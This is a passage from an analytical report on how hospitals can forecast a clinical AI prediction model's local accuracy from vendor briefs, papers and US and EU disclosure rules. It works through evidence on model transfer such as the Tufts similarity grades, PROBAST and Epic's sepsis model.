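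The figure is low partly because the list combines 15 guidelines, and no vendor would write a brief to satisfy them all at once. Against one guideline at a time, the median was 54%, but it ranged from 15% to 71% depending on the guideline. Which items were missing matters more to a deployer. At least 90% of the documents covered most of the commonly requested items, such as the outcome definition, the AUROC, internal validation and the intended use. Half or fewer covered subgroup results by age, sex, race or ethnicity, and half or fewer covered net benefit. A hospital could therefore usually find out what the model predicts and how well it ranks patients overall, but often not which patients it makes more errors on. These documents predate the 2025 US disclosure rules, so current ones may be more complete.

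Published papers have different gaps. In *Trends in the conduct and reporting of clinical prediction model development and validation*, Yang, Kors and colleagues (2022) asked whether papers give other investigators enough information to test a model on their own data. They reviewed 422 studies from 2009 to 2019, which had developed 579 models from electronic health records. Three of their findings affect a forecast:

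- Fewer than 20% of the models came with code lists for the target population and the outcome. These are the lists of diagnosis, drug or test codes that determine who counts as a patient and who counts as a case.
- About half of the regression models came without the complete formula, even though it is usually short enough to print in a small table.
- Only about 10% of the models had an external validation in the same paper.

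There was little improvement over the eleven years. Without code lists, a hospital has to guess how the developers counted the outcome before it can measure how common that outcome is among its own patients. It also can't calculate a patient's predicted risk without the formula, unless it buys the finished software and runs the model that way.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of its review for most of the medical devices it regulates, but the summaries for AI devices often leave out basic facts about training and performance. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the summaries of 1,012 AI devices on 17 points, such as the source of the training data and the measures of accuracy. The average score was 3.3. More than half of the summaries gave no performance figure, and scores rose by less than one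 point after the FDA published principles of good practice in 2021. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 691 devices and reports that 47% of the summaries left out the study design, 53% the size of the training sample and 96% the demographic details of the patients. Both audits cover only the public summaries, and the FDA and customers who asked the manufacturer may have seen much more.

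A complete document can also be wrong. The letter from the California Department of Justice cites a 2024 settlement between the Texas attorney general and a healthcare AI company over false claims about its products. A hospital that has only the documents can't directly check the figures in them.

### What US rules require

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies software for electronic health records. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so vendors have a strong reason to meet ONC's conditions. In a rule known as HTI-1, ONC (2024) added new conditions for software that supports clinical decisions. From January 2025, a vendor that supplied a predictive tool with certified software had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". They cover:

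- the tool's output, its developer and who paid for it;
- its intended use, patients, users and role in decisions;
- known risks, limitations and uses to avoid;
- the inclusion and exclusion criteria for the training data, the demographic make-up of those data and their relevance to the intended setting;
- the steps taken to make the tool fair;
- any external validation, including where it took place, who did it and on which patients;
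- measures of accuracy and fairness in the source data and in external data, and any studies of the effect on patients;
- plans for monitoring and updates.

A hospital with good answers on all of these could make a much better forecast than one with a typical brief. But the rule let developers choose which accuracy measures to report, so a developer could give an AUROC and nothing on calibration. A developer with no external validation could also comply by marking those entries as unavailable. The hospital would then learn there was no external evidence, which is useful but doesn't help it forecast a performance figure.

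ONC estimated that hospitals would use the information to choose more accurate models, and that this could save up to $3 billion over ten years for sepsis alone. The estimate depends on hospitals being able to tell from the documents which model would be more accurate for their own patients.

Less than a year after the requirement took effect, ONC proposed to remove it in a rule known as HTI-5, which appeared in the Federal Register (2025) that December. It gave several reasons:

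- Developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes.
- ONC knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one. It also had none that the attributes had led anyone to drop a poor algorithm or test one on local data.
- It had found no research showing that the attributes improved hospitals' choices, and concluded that the expected savings were not appearing.
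- The requirement covered vendors of certified records software but not other companies selling similar AI.
- Developers said that it was a burden and held back innovation, and a 2025 executive order told agencies to remove barriers to AI.

The evidence on use is weak. The report about clinicians came from a letter by the EHR Association, which represents the vendors that had to comply. The proposal cites no survey of hospitals and no records of how often users opened the attributes, so the absence of public evidence may mean only that nobody counted.

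The evidence for keeping the requirements is not much better. The California Department of Justice objected that hospitals need more information, citing an inquiry into healthcare algorithms that it opened in 2022. Many hospitals told it that they relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased, and that vendors withheld important information as proprietary. It also cited a March 2025 CHAI survey in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The inquiry began before the attributes existed, and CHAI is a coalition that promotes model cards, so its members are likely to favour transparency. Both sources show that hospitals want information, but not that they use it. California accepted that some providers may find the cards hard to use, but argued for improving the cards instead of dropping them. TechTarget reports that WEDI, a health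 information industry group, also opposed changing the requirements.

ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). The proposal would have removed 34, so ONC dropped many of its planned changes, but it kept this one. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), developers no longer have to display the source attributes, keep them up to date, or meet the certification requirements for managing the risks of predictive tools. The EHR Association (2026) was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations.

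Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says the requirement ends on 28 December 2026. It reports that ONC repeated its arguments that the requirement is burdensome and that clinicians rarely open the cards, and added that the safety of algorithms falls under the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers are the hospital teams responsible for governance, procurement and safety. This seems to be the stronger argument, because a hospital makes its forecast before it switches a tool on. A committee usually makes that forecast, and it may need the card even if clinicians never open it.

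The FDA won't fully fill the gap, because many tools inside health records fall outside its device reviews. Under the nondiscrimination rule, hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, so they still need a list of inputs from the vendor. For everything else, Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to require them again with every model update. A large health system can probably insist on this, but a small hospital may have to accept what the vendor offers.

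### What EU rules require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 formally requires more. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device, as would normally be the case for a sepsis alert. The provider of a high-risk system must write two documents.

The instructions for use that deployers receive must cover the intended purpose, known risks, human oversight, maintenance and the level of accuracy, including the metrics used to measure it. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for specific groups, specifications for the input data, and relevant information about the training and test data. Because these last three items are required only "where appropriate", providers have some room to omit the details that deployers most need to predict whether a system will transfer.

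The Act requires the provider to state the accuracy that it found in its tests and "which can be expected" in use, along with any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. This is in effect a forecast, but every deployer gets the same instructions, and no single figure could have been right for both hospital A and hospital B. A provider would do better to state a range and explain which local conditions lead to results at the lower end.

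Technical documentation is more detailed. It must describe where the training data came from, how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned the data, and how it tested the system, and it must include signed and dated test reports. The Act names datasheets in these requirements. The documentation is meant to let authorities and assessment bodies check that the system complies with the law, and the provider has no general duty to show the documentation to deployers.

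None of this yet applies to medical devices. Under the Act as passed, the duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for most of the high-risk uses it lists and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Even on the earlier timetable, a hospital can't count on AI Act instructions for a sepsis alert before August 2027. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so documents for older products may take longer. Medical device law already requires instructions for use, but it lacks the AI Act's specific items on training data.

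### Who sees each document

The fullest description of a system is often in a file that the deployer never sees. In Europe this is the technical documentation, and in the United States it is the manufacturer's submission to the FDA, which the public sees only in summary. Any hospital with access to the journal can read a published paper, but a vendor brief is for customers. The HTI-1 attributes were never public either. Healthcare Dive describes the duty as giving access to "a limited set of identified users", so a hospital still comparing vendors had no right to see them.

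Regulators can also learn about problems after a system is in use and not disclose them. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps to decide whether treatments qualify for payment. In the first three months, the agency in charge sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems including late decisions and apparently wrong denials, but did not announce this. The records came out through a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They show that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas and that human review raised the figure to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. Another organisation considering the same system would want to know this, but the vendor did not have to include it in any document.

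### Disclosures that would help most

A deployer that can negotiate should ask for the information that would most change its forecast. The developer should already have most of this information, or be able to produce it without releasing patient records.

- **The outcome definition as code.** A hospital can run the developer's code on its past records and count its cases exactly as the developer did, before it has run the model. Suppose hospital B's figure of 7% came from its own criteria for sepsis, and the developer's code finds only 4%. The upper limit on the PPV would fall from 14% to 8% (40 of 500 alerts), and hospital B would know that the alert cannot meet its standard of one correct alert in ten.

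- **Error tables by input.** The developer should give the number of correct alerts, false alerts and missed cases for combinations of the inputs that affect errors most, and the hospital can then weight the groups by its own case-mix. Counts are better than percentages, because the hospital can merge groups and see how uncertain each figure is. Four age bands, with and without kidney disease, in and out of intensive care, make 16 groups. The Boston study of Epic's model had about 1,050 stays with sepsis, or 66 per group on average. If the alert caught 62% of them, the 95% confidence interval would be about 12 percentage points either way. Much finer tables would be mostly noise, so a developer with many important inputs should also supply a formula that estimates the error from them.

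- **Results for every site.** A deployer can use these to work out a prediction interval. Suppose a developer tests a model at five hospitals and finds AUROCs of 0.70, 0.74, 0.78, 0.82 and 0.86. The average is 0.78, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.86. The standard deviation is 0.063, and the prediction interval for a sixth hospital is 0.78 ± 2.78 × 0.063 × √(1 + 1/5), or 0.59 to 0.97. (The 2.78 allows for having only five sites, and the calculation ignores chance variation within each site.) A brief that reported only the average and its confidence interval would make the model look far more predictable than it is. Each site's outcome rate, alert rate and type of hospital would also help, because the deployer could look for the sites most like its own.

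- **Input summaries with correlations.** Averages and spreads show how each input differs between two sites, but not how the inputs combine. If a model adds up two inputs with equal weights, and each has a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the total is 2 + 2r, where r is their correlation. The standard deviation of the total is 1.41 if the inputs are uncorrelated and 1.73 if r is 0.5. A wider spread of scores usually makes patients easier to rank, so two hospitals with the same averages and spreads can have different AUROCs. A model with 20 inputs has only 190 correlations, which fit on one page. The developer should add how often each input is missing and when staff normally record it.

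- **Known dependence on local practice.** Some inputs reflect what staff do as well as how ill the patient is. If an order for a blood test raises the score, the alert will come later at a hospital where doctors order that test later. The developer can find such inputs by checking which ones drive the score and asking clinicians at its own sites what leads to each entry in the record. It should list them along with the local routine, such as "nurses take a full set of observations every four hours", because a hospital that takes them every eight hours would then know which inputs will be out of date when the model uses them.

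## Comparing the two settings on paper

A hospital can use the developer's documents to judge how closely its own setting matches the one they describe. This requires clinical expertise but no patient records. Researchers at Tufts Medical Center have used published models for heart and circulatory disease to test how well such judgements predict a model's performance.

### Making the comparison

A hospital should first check that it can supply every input. Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of cardiovascular disease clinical prediction models*, tried to match 674 models to records from clinical trials. They could match only 104, and the most common obstacle was that the trials had not collected variables the models needed. A hospital may also record an input in a form the model can't use. *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model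 for acute kidney injury* describes a model whose second most important input was a particular code for the antibiotic vancomycin. The other hospitals in the study coded their drugs differently, so this input was missing at all of them.

The hospital then compares the two settings on six points:

| Point of comparison | Example of a difference that can matter |
|---|---|
| Recruitment setting | Patients in the emergency department or patients already admitted |
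| Inclusion rules | People having a heart attack now or people who had one months ago |
| Treatment | Clot-dissolving drugs or a procedure to open the artery |
| Era | Patients treated before or after a new type of stent |
| Follow-up | Deaths within 30 days or deaths within a year |
| Outcome definition | Coronary heart disease alone or coronary disease and stroke together |

Differences that look small on paper can have large effects. Many of the deaths from a suddenly blocked coronary artery happen in the first 24 to 48 hours. A model built in the emergency department has learned partly from those early deaths, while patients on a ward have already survived some of that period. Outcome definitions also need careful comparison. *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations* reviews tests of three heart risk models. It excludes tests that counted strokes for the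 two older models, and tests that counted only coronary disease for the newest, because the models don't predict those outcomes.

Finally, the hospital grades how similar the two populations are. The Tufts team calls them "related" if a clinician can find no clinically relevant difference between them, and "distantly related" if there is at least one. A third grade, "closely related", is only for tests on data the developer set aside from its own dataset by time or place. A hospital that contributed no data to the developer can therefore reach "related" at best.

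The team had planned to use one set of grading rules for all diseases. According to its full report, *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*, outside advisers who saw early results pointed out that general rules missed distinctions such as the one between a current and a past heart attack. Cardiologists then wrote separate rules for each of ten conditions. A hospital assessing a sepsis alert would likewise need rules written by people who treat sepsis.

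One pair of trials shows the kind of mismatch the rules are meant to catch. Researchers had built a heart attack model on the GUSTO-I trial, in which every patient received clot-dissolving drugs. The Tufts team tested it on another trial, ENRICHD. Both trials enrolled heart attack patients, but patients could join ENRICHD after leaving hospital, and fewer than half had received the drugs. The model ranked ENRICHD patients much less well, and the team puts the loss at 24%.

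### What the grades predict

Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021) ran the largest test of this method in *External validations of cardiovascular clinical prediction models*. They searched the literature for external validations of 1,382 models and found 2,030, but 58% of the models had none. For the ten most studied conditions, two clinicians read the published descriptions of the source and test populations and graded the similarity of 1,702 pairs.

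The study measures change in discrimination on a scale that starts at an AUROC of 0.5:

change = (AUROC in the test − AUROC at development) / (AUROC at development − 0.5)

A fall from 0.80 to 0.77 is therefore a loss of 10%, because the model has lost 0.03 of the 0.30 by which it beat guessing. The same formula turns the study's results into a forecast for a hospital whose documents report an AUROC of 0.80:

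| Grade | Pairs graded | Median change (middle half of results) | Forecast AUROC (middle half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closely related | 123 | −3.7% (−13.2% to +3.1%) | 0.79 (0.76 to 0.81) |
| Related | 862 | −9.0% (−27.6% to +3.9%) | 0.77 (0.72 to 0.81) |
| Distantly related | 717 | −17.2% (−42.3% to 0%) | 0.75 (0.67 to 0.80) |

The medians fall in the expected order, but they are only about 0.02 apart, while the middle half of the "related" results spans 0.09. An AUROC of 0.78 would be unremarkable under any of the three grades. Half of all results lie outside these ranges, so a forecast with 95% confidence would need a much wider range.

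A hospital that skipped the comparison could use the study's overall figures instead, a median change of −11.1% with the middle half of results between −32.4% and +2.7%. It would then forecast an AUROC of 0.77, with a middle half from 0.70 to 0.81. Learning that the populations are related does not change the central forecast and raises the bottom of that range by only 0.02. Learning that they are distantly related is more useful. If the hospital wanted an AUROC of at least 0.75, its chance would be just under a half for a distantly related population, compared with between a half and three quarters for a related one.

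Some of the spread is due to chance, which no grading system could remove. The median test had 861 patients, of whom 68 had the outcome. With these numbers, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about ±0.07. True performance therefore varies less between hospitals than the results in the table do.

The grades also became less informative when Wessler and colleagues adjusted for other study features, such as the data source and whether the developers ran the test themselves. Discrimination still fell about ten percentage points more in distantly related populations than in closely related ones (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 18.8). The difference between related and closely related populations shrank to 1.3 points, with an interval that easily included zero. These analyses used the 1,054 graded pairs with both AUROCs available. A difference of more than 40% in the outcome rate, which a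 hospital could easily check, did not predict a loss of discrimination.

Results also varied by disease. For heart valve disease, the median loss was 6% in related populations and 32% in distantly related ones, so the grade was very informative. For models that predict who in the general population will develop heart disease, the median losses were 15% and 16%. For chronic heart failure, the median loss was larger in related populations (21%) than in distantly related ones (17%), though this result came from only 62 pairs.

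The direction of the change is somewhat easier to predict than its size. Wessler and colleagues report that discrimination fell in 81% of tests, but this count appears to include tests of models with no development AUROC. Of the 1,147 tests with both figures, 795 (69%) showed a fall. The published AUROC also helps predict the direction. Eight of the ten most tested models had a published development AUROC. All six with a figure above 0.78 had a lower median in later tests, including one that fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Of the other two, one stayed at 0.74 and one rose from 0.61 to 0.66. Eight models is a small sample, but this pattern is what one would expect if the highest published figures are partly due to luck.

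### A test on trial data

Collins and colleagues suspect that researchers mostly publish favourable tests, especially of models they developed themselves, which would bias any forecast based on published tests. Gulati and colleagues avoided this problem by running the tests themselves. They applied their 104 models to trial data in 158 combinations, covering heart failure, sudden coronary disease and the prevention of heart disease in healthy people. Clinical experts graded 57 of these as related and 101 as distantly related, without knowing the models' original AUROCs or the outcome rates in either population.

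The losses were much larger than in the literature. The median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Models lost 30% of their discrimination in related populations (middle half 16% to 45%) and 55% in distantly related ones (40% to 68%). For a documented AUROC of 0.80, the forecasts would be 0.71 (middle half 0.67 to 0.75) and 0.64 (0.60 to 0.68). These ranges barely overlap, so the grades separated good results from bad ones better than they had in the literature. But the same grade, "related", gives a forecast of 0.77 from one study and 0.71 from the other.

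Much of this gap probably comes from the narrower case-mix of trials. To measure this effect, the team calculated the model-based c-statistic, which is the AUROC a model would have on the trial's patients if its predicted risks were exactly right. Any fall from the development AUROC to this figure is due to case-mix, and any further fall is due to errors in the model. Case-mix accounted for about two thirds of the loss in related populations and about half in distantly related ones. An ordinary hospital with a broad mix of patients should lose less, so its result probably lies between the forecasts from the two studies.

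Gulati and colleagues also measured calibration, which published tests often leave out. One measure was the calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme, meaning too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. The median slope was 0.77 in related populations and 0.59 in distantly related ones. If a model puts one patient's odds of the outcome at ten times another's, the true ratio is about six at a slope of 0.77 and about four at 0.59.

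The clinicians' grade did not predict how far the predicted risks were from the observed ones. The average error was about half the outcome rate in both groups (0.53 and 0.52), so if 10% of patients have the outcome, predictions are off by about five percentage points on average. This is probably because much of the error came from predictions that were too high or too low overall. Adjusting only the model's intercept, which moves all the predictions up or down together, cut the error by a median of 56%. The clinicians did not know the outcome rates, so they had little basis for judging the overall level. A hospital that knows its own rate can judge it better.

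### Harm at the hospital's threshold

The most practical test in the study concerned net benefit. The team called a model harmful at a given threshold if its net benefit was lower than that of the better simple policy, treating everybody or treating nobody. It could assess 132 of the 158 combinations:

| | Harmful at a threshold of half the outcome rate | At the outcome rate | At twice the outcome rate | Anywhere in this range |
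|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model as published | 55% | 8% | 44% | 91% |
| Intercept adjusted | 49% | 0% | 40% | 73% |
| Intercept and slope adjusted | 19% | 0% | 20% | 53% |
| All coefficients re-estimated | 17% | 0% | 22% | 48% |

The 91% sounds worse than it is, because a model counts as harmful if it does worse than the simple policy at any threshold in the range, even one no doctor would use. Gulati and colleagues concede that this criterion may be too pessimistic. The figures for single thresholds are more useful to a hospital that knows at what risk it would act. When that risk is close to the average, treating everybody and treating nobody are about equally good, and even a mediocre model improves on both. When it is far from the average, one of those policies is already nearly right for most patients, and a poorly calibrated model can easily do worse.

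A deployer can check on paper how far its threshold is from its outcome rate. The Boston hospitals had sepsis in 3.3% of stays, so a similar hospital that wanted staff to act at a 10% risk would be using a threshold about three times its outcome rate, which is further from the rate than any threshold in the study. That hospital should be more cautious than one whose threshold is near its outcome rate, even if both have the same documents and the same AUROC.

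But the similarity grade did not help with this decision. The Tufts team's full report found no significant difference in net benefit between related and distantly related populations. The models for sudden coronary disease showed a sign of a difference, since at twice the outcome rate 8% of related and 40% of distantly related combinations were harmful, but this came from only 28 tests.

A hospital that has only documents cannot adjust the models this way, because doing so requires local outcome data. The improvement may also be smaller in practice than in the table, because the team adjusted and assessed each model on data from the same trial.

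These results have other limits. The trials were mostly old, and the models date from 2015 or earlier. The team used whichever trials were publicly available and could seldom test a model on more than one. The team also describes its grading as inherently subjective and hard to extend to other diseases. Newer AI models may behave differently, but there is less evidence about them. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* covers 572 studies of AI models for intensive care, only 84 of which included an external validation. Of those 84, 77 used US data and 67 used the same public database, MIMIC. A hospital outside the US will seldom find a published test from a setting like its own.

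### Judging how the developer built the model

Documents also show how carefully the developer worked, and this may predict performance at least as well as similarity does. Venema, Wessler and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)*, applied a short checklist to the same collection of models. It has six items:

- how the developer assessed the outcome;
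- whether there were enough outcomes for the number of candidate inputs;
- how the developer handled continuous inputs such as age;
- how the developer handled missing data;
- whether the developer chose inputs by testing them one at a time;
- whether the developer corrected for overfitting, which is when a model fits chance patterns in its own data.

A model with a fault on any item counts as having a high risk of bias. Of the 556 models with at least one usable external test, 529 had a high risk and 20 had a low risk. The low-risk models lost a median of 0.9% of their discrimination in new data (the middle half ranged from a 6.2% loss to a 4.2% gain), while the high-risk models lost a median of 12% (from a 33% loss to a 2.6% gain). For a documented AUROC of 0.80, the forecast is therefore 0.80 for a low-risk model (middle half 0.78 to 0.81) and 0.76 for a high-risk one (middle half 0.70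 to 0.81).

The range for low-risk models is narrower than any of the ranges based on similarity. The pattern was similar in related and distantly related populations, and it remained after adjustment for other features of the studies. The Tufts team designed the checklist so that research assistants could complete it in about 15 minutes, which is much less time than a clinical comparison takes. Its weakness is that only 5% of models pass, so the favourable forecast is based on 20 models and will not apply to most models a hospital is offered.

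### Measuring the difference between hospitals

Clinicians' grades are coarse, so a precise measurement of how two populations differ might predict performance better. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) tested this in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, using eICU, a database of intensive-care stays across the United States. They took the ten hospitals with the most stays, built a model at each one to predict death in hospital, and tested it at the others. All the models used the same 14 inputs and the same number of patients, so differences in inputs or sample size could not explain differences in performance.

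The median AUROC at the test hospital was 0.80, only 0.018 lower than at the hospital where the model came from. But the middle half of the changes ranged from a fall of 0.065 to a rise of 0.032. Models from the hospital with the most stays had a larger median fall of 0.087.

The team also calculated a statistical distance between the records of each pair of hospitals, using all the inputs at once. Every pair differed significantly, but the size of the distance correlated only weakly with the loss of AUROC or calibration. This fits the theory, because the distance reflects all differences in the inputs, not only those in prediction error modifiers, and doesn't reflect changes in how the inputs relate to the outcome. Singh and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a different measure, based on how easily a classifier could tell the two populations apart, explained performance well.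 The settings in that study differed mainly in case-mix, which made performance easier to forecast.

Region, number of beds and teaching status, the facts about a hospital that a brief is most likely to mention, explained only some of the differences between the hospitals' data. A vendor's assurance that its model works in "large teaching hospitals in the Midwest" is therefore weak evidence that it will work in any particular one.

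When the team pooled hospitals into four regions, the median loss of AUROC fell to 0.001, and the median calibration slope rose from 0.85 to 0.97. This seems to support forecasts between broad regions, but the regional models were trained on 5,000 patients instead of 1,631, which probably accounts for some of the improvement. A region's result is also an average over many hospitals, in which good and bad sites can cancel out, while the deployer needs to know about one site.

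Good overall figures also didn't guarantee similar safety for different groups. When models moved between single hospitals, the share of deaths they missed differed by a median of nine percentage points between Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, taken together, and all other patients. Pooling by region cut this gap to four points. The gap favoured different groups at different hospitals and didn't track the AUROC or the calibration slope, so a hospital can't infer it from those figures and would need error rates by group.

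### Adjusting the PPV for local prevalence

Some forecasts require only arithmetic. Suppose a brief reports a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in a population where 10% of patients have the condition, and the hospital knows that only 2% of its own patients do. If sensitivity and specificity both carry over, the results per 1,000 patients are:

| | Source | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
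| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| PPV | 47% | 14% |
| Net benefit at p = 10% | 70 | 5 |
| Net benefit at p = 20% | 58 | −9 |

The number of false alerts hardly changes, because nearly everybody is free of the condition in both places, but this hospital has far fewer cases to find. A brief that gives only the PPV of 47% would badly mislead it. Based on the calculation, the hospital should expect six false alerts for every correct one, and should leave the system off if it will accept no more than five alerts per case.

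The weak point is the assumption that specificity carries over. If it were 85% at the hospital instead of 90%, there would be 147 false alerts, the PPV would be 10%, and the net benefit at p = 10% would drop to about zero. A five-point error in sensitivity would matter much less because it would change the number of correct alerts by only one.

The forecast can even get the direction of the change wrong, as it did for both the youngest and the oldest Boston patients. The PPV would stay at 47% only if the alert's specificity at the hospital were about 98%. The Boston alert's specificity was roughly 99% among patients under 34, so this is possible, though it seems unlikely.

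Both errors have the same cause. Patients are often healthier in general where a disease is rare, and so set off fewer false alerts, and are often sicker where it is common. A hospital should therefore trust the calculation most when its patients resemble the source patients in age and general health and differ mainly in how many have the condition. For other cases, *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) suggests weighting the developer's results for each disease subgroup by the hospital's own case-mix.

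### When the development data may be enough

Sperrin and colleagues also make the strongest argument for relying on documents. They hold that the important test of a model is in the population where it will be used, and that the development data can sometimes provide this test. Their example is T-MACS, a model that predicts heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. If a Manchester hospital built the model on its own patients and wants to use it on similar ones, it would learn little from other hospitals' results and more from a thorough internal validation, which tests the model on the development data and corrects for overfitting. Collins and colleagues agree that a new external validation might not be needed immediately if the development data are large and represent the target population, including how staff measure the inputs and the outcome.

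Collins and colleagues give an example of a model that transfers well within one country. The ISARIC 4C model predicts which adults with COVID-19 will deteriorate, and its developers used data from 74,944 patients in nine regions of the United Kingdom. They repeatedly built the model on eight regions and tested it on the ninth, and the AUROC was always between 0.75 and 0.77. A British hospital that read this could reasonably forecast an AUROC of about 0.76. By contrast, the COVID-19 model that other researchers tested in 16 countries had a prediction interval for the AUROC of 0.63 to 0.87. The models differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that hospitals with similar patients and a shared health system get similar results.

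The Tufts results allow a rough check of the argument. The "closely related" tests used data that the developers set aside from their own collections, so these populations were about as representative as an outside test can be. The median loss in discrimination was small, at 3.7%, but a quarter of the tests lost more than 13%, enough to lower an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.76 or less. Many of these models probably didn't meet the argument's other condition, sound methods, since most models in the collection had methodological faults. The low-risk models, with a median loss of 0.9%, are closer to what Collins and colleagues have in mind. For discrimination, then, the argument holds up fairly well when the developer used sound methods and the populations match.

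It is less well supported for calibration and for single hospitals. The consistent ISARIC figures are AUROCs, which do not measure whether the predicted risks were too high or too low. Each region also had at least 3,000 patients, so differences between its hospitals could have averaged out, as they may have in the eICU data.

The argument also gives little help to a vendor's typical customer. Sperrin and colleagues say that a London hospital wanting to adopt the Manchester model should run a new test on London patients, because performance in one population gives little indication of performance in another. They would relax this only if earlier tests covered sufficiently similar settings and the model performed consistently across them. To check this, the hospital has to compare patients, treatments and definitions as before, with the same uncertainty about which differences matter. Collins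 and colleagues conclude that most models still need to be evaluated on new data.

Even the Manchester hospital would use the model on patients who arrive after the development data end. No developer can remove this difference, and Sperrin and colleagues note that such a gap in time always exists. EuroSCORE went out of date in this way as heart surgery improved.

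## Checking the developer's figures against results at other sites

If other hospitals have already tested a model, a deployer can compare their results with the developer's before running the model. Epic's sepsis model is a good case because Epic told its customers what accuracy to expect, and outside researchers have since tested both versions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) calls the model perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in healthcare.

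### Version 1 at the University of Michigan

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. It is a logistic regression that converts a weighted sum of inputs into a score from 0 to 100. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters. In its brief for customers, Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

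Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63. They set the alert at a score of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. Scaled down to 1,000 stays, the results come to roughly this:

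| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The alert caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the alerts were correct. A hospital that trusted the brief's AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 would have expected an alert with this specificity (83%) to catch 52% to 65% of cases, assuming that scores follow bell curves of equal width in patients with and without sepsis. Under the same assumption, an AUROC of 0.63 implies 31%, close to the observed 33%.

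For a hospital that accepts ten alerts per case, the net benefit is 22 − 159/9, or about 4 per 1,000 stays, so the alert is just worth having. But doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but about 5 of the 22 patients it caught. If only those five alerts count as correct and the other 17 as false, the net benefit falls to about −15.

### Why the two figures differed

Much of the gap comes from how Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis and dated its onset, as study co-author Karandeep Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used public health surveillance criteria together with diagnosis codes, which it counted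 only if the patient's records also showed signs of inflammation and organ failure.

Hospitals bill differently, so an outcome taken from billing codes can mean different things in different places. Clinicians also miss some cases of sepsis, and a model trained on the cases they recognised may not learn to find the others. Dutta and colleagues mention a hospital study that used diagnosis codes as its outcome and found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1, at the top of Epic's range. This supports Singh's view that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently.

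Outsiders disagree about what Epic's definition was. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) write in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that Epic originally classified cases by lactic acid values.

Antibiotics raise a separate problem because version 1 uses them as an input. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order enters the record and the score rises. If the evaluator counts the higher score as a prediction, the model's AUROC partly reflects the doctor's diagnosis, even though an alert at that point would give the doctor no new information.

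Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the timing matters. They used 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, took the highest score from each stay, and changed only the point at which they stopped counting scores:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
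| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Before the first such order, the model ranked patients slightly worse than guessing would.

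Antibiotics and other orders probably don't explain the whole fall from 0.62 to 0.47, since a model that has to predict earlier also has less information. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, when it had to predict earlier. The AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so perhaps 0.06 of that comes from its greater reliance on what clinicians do.

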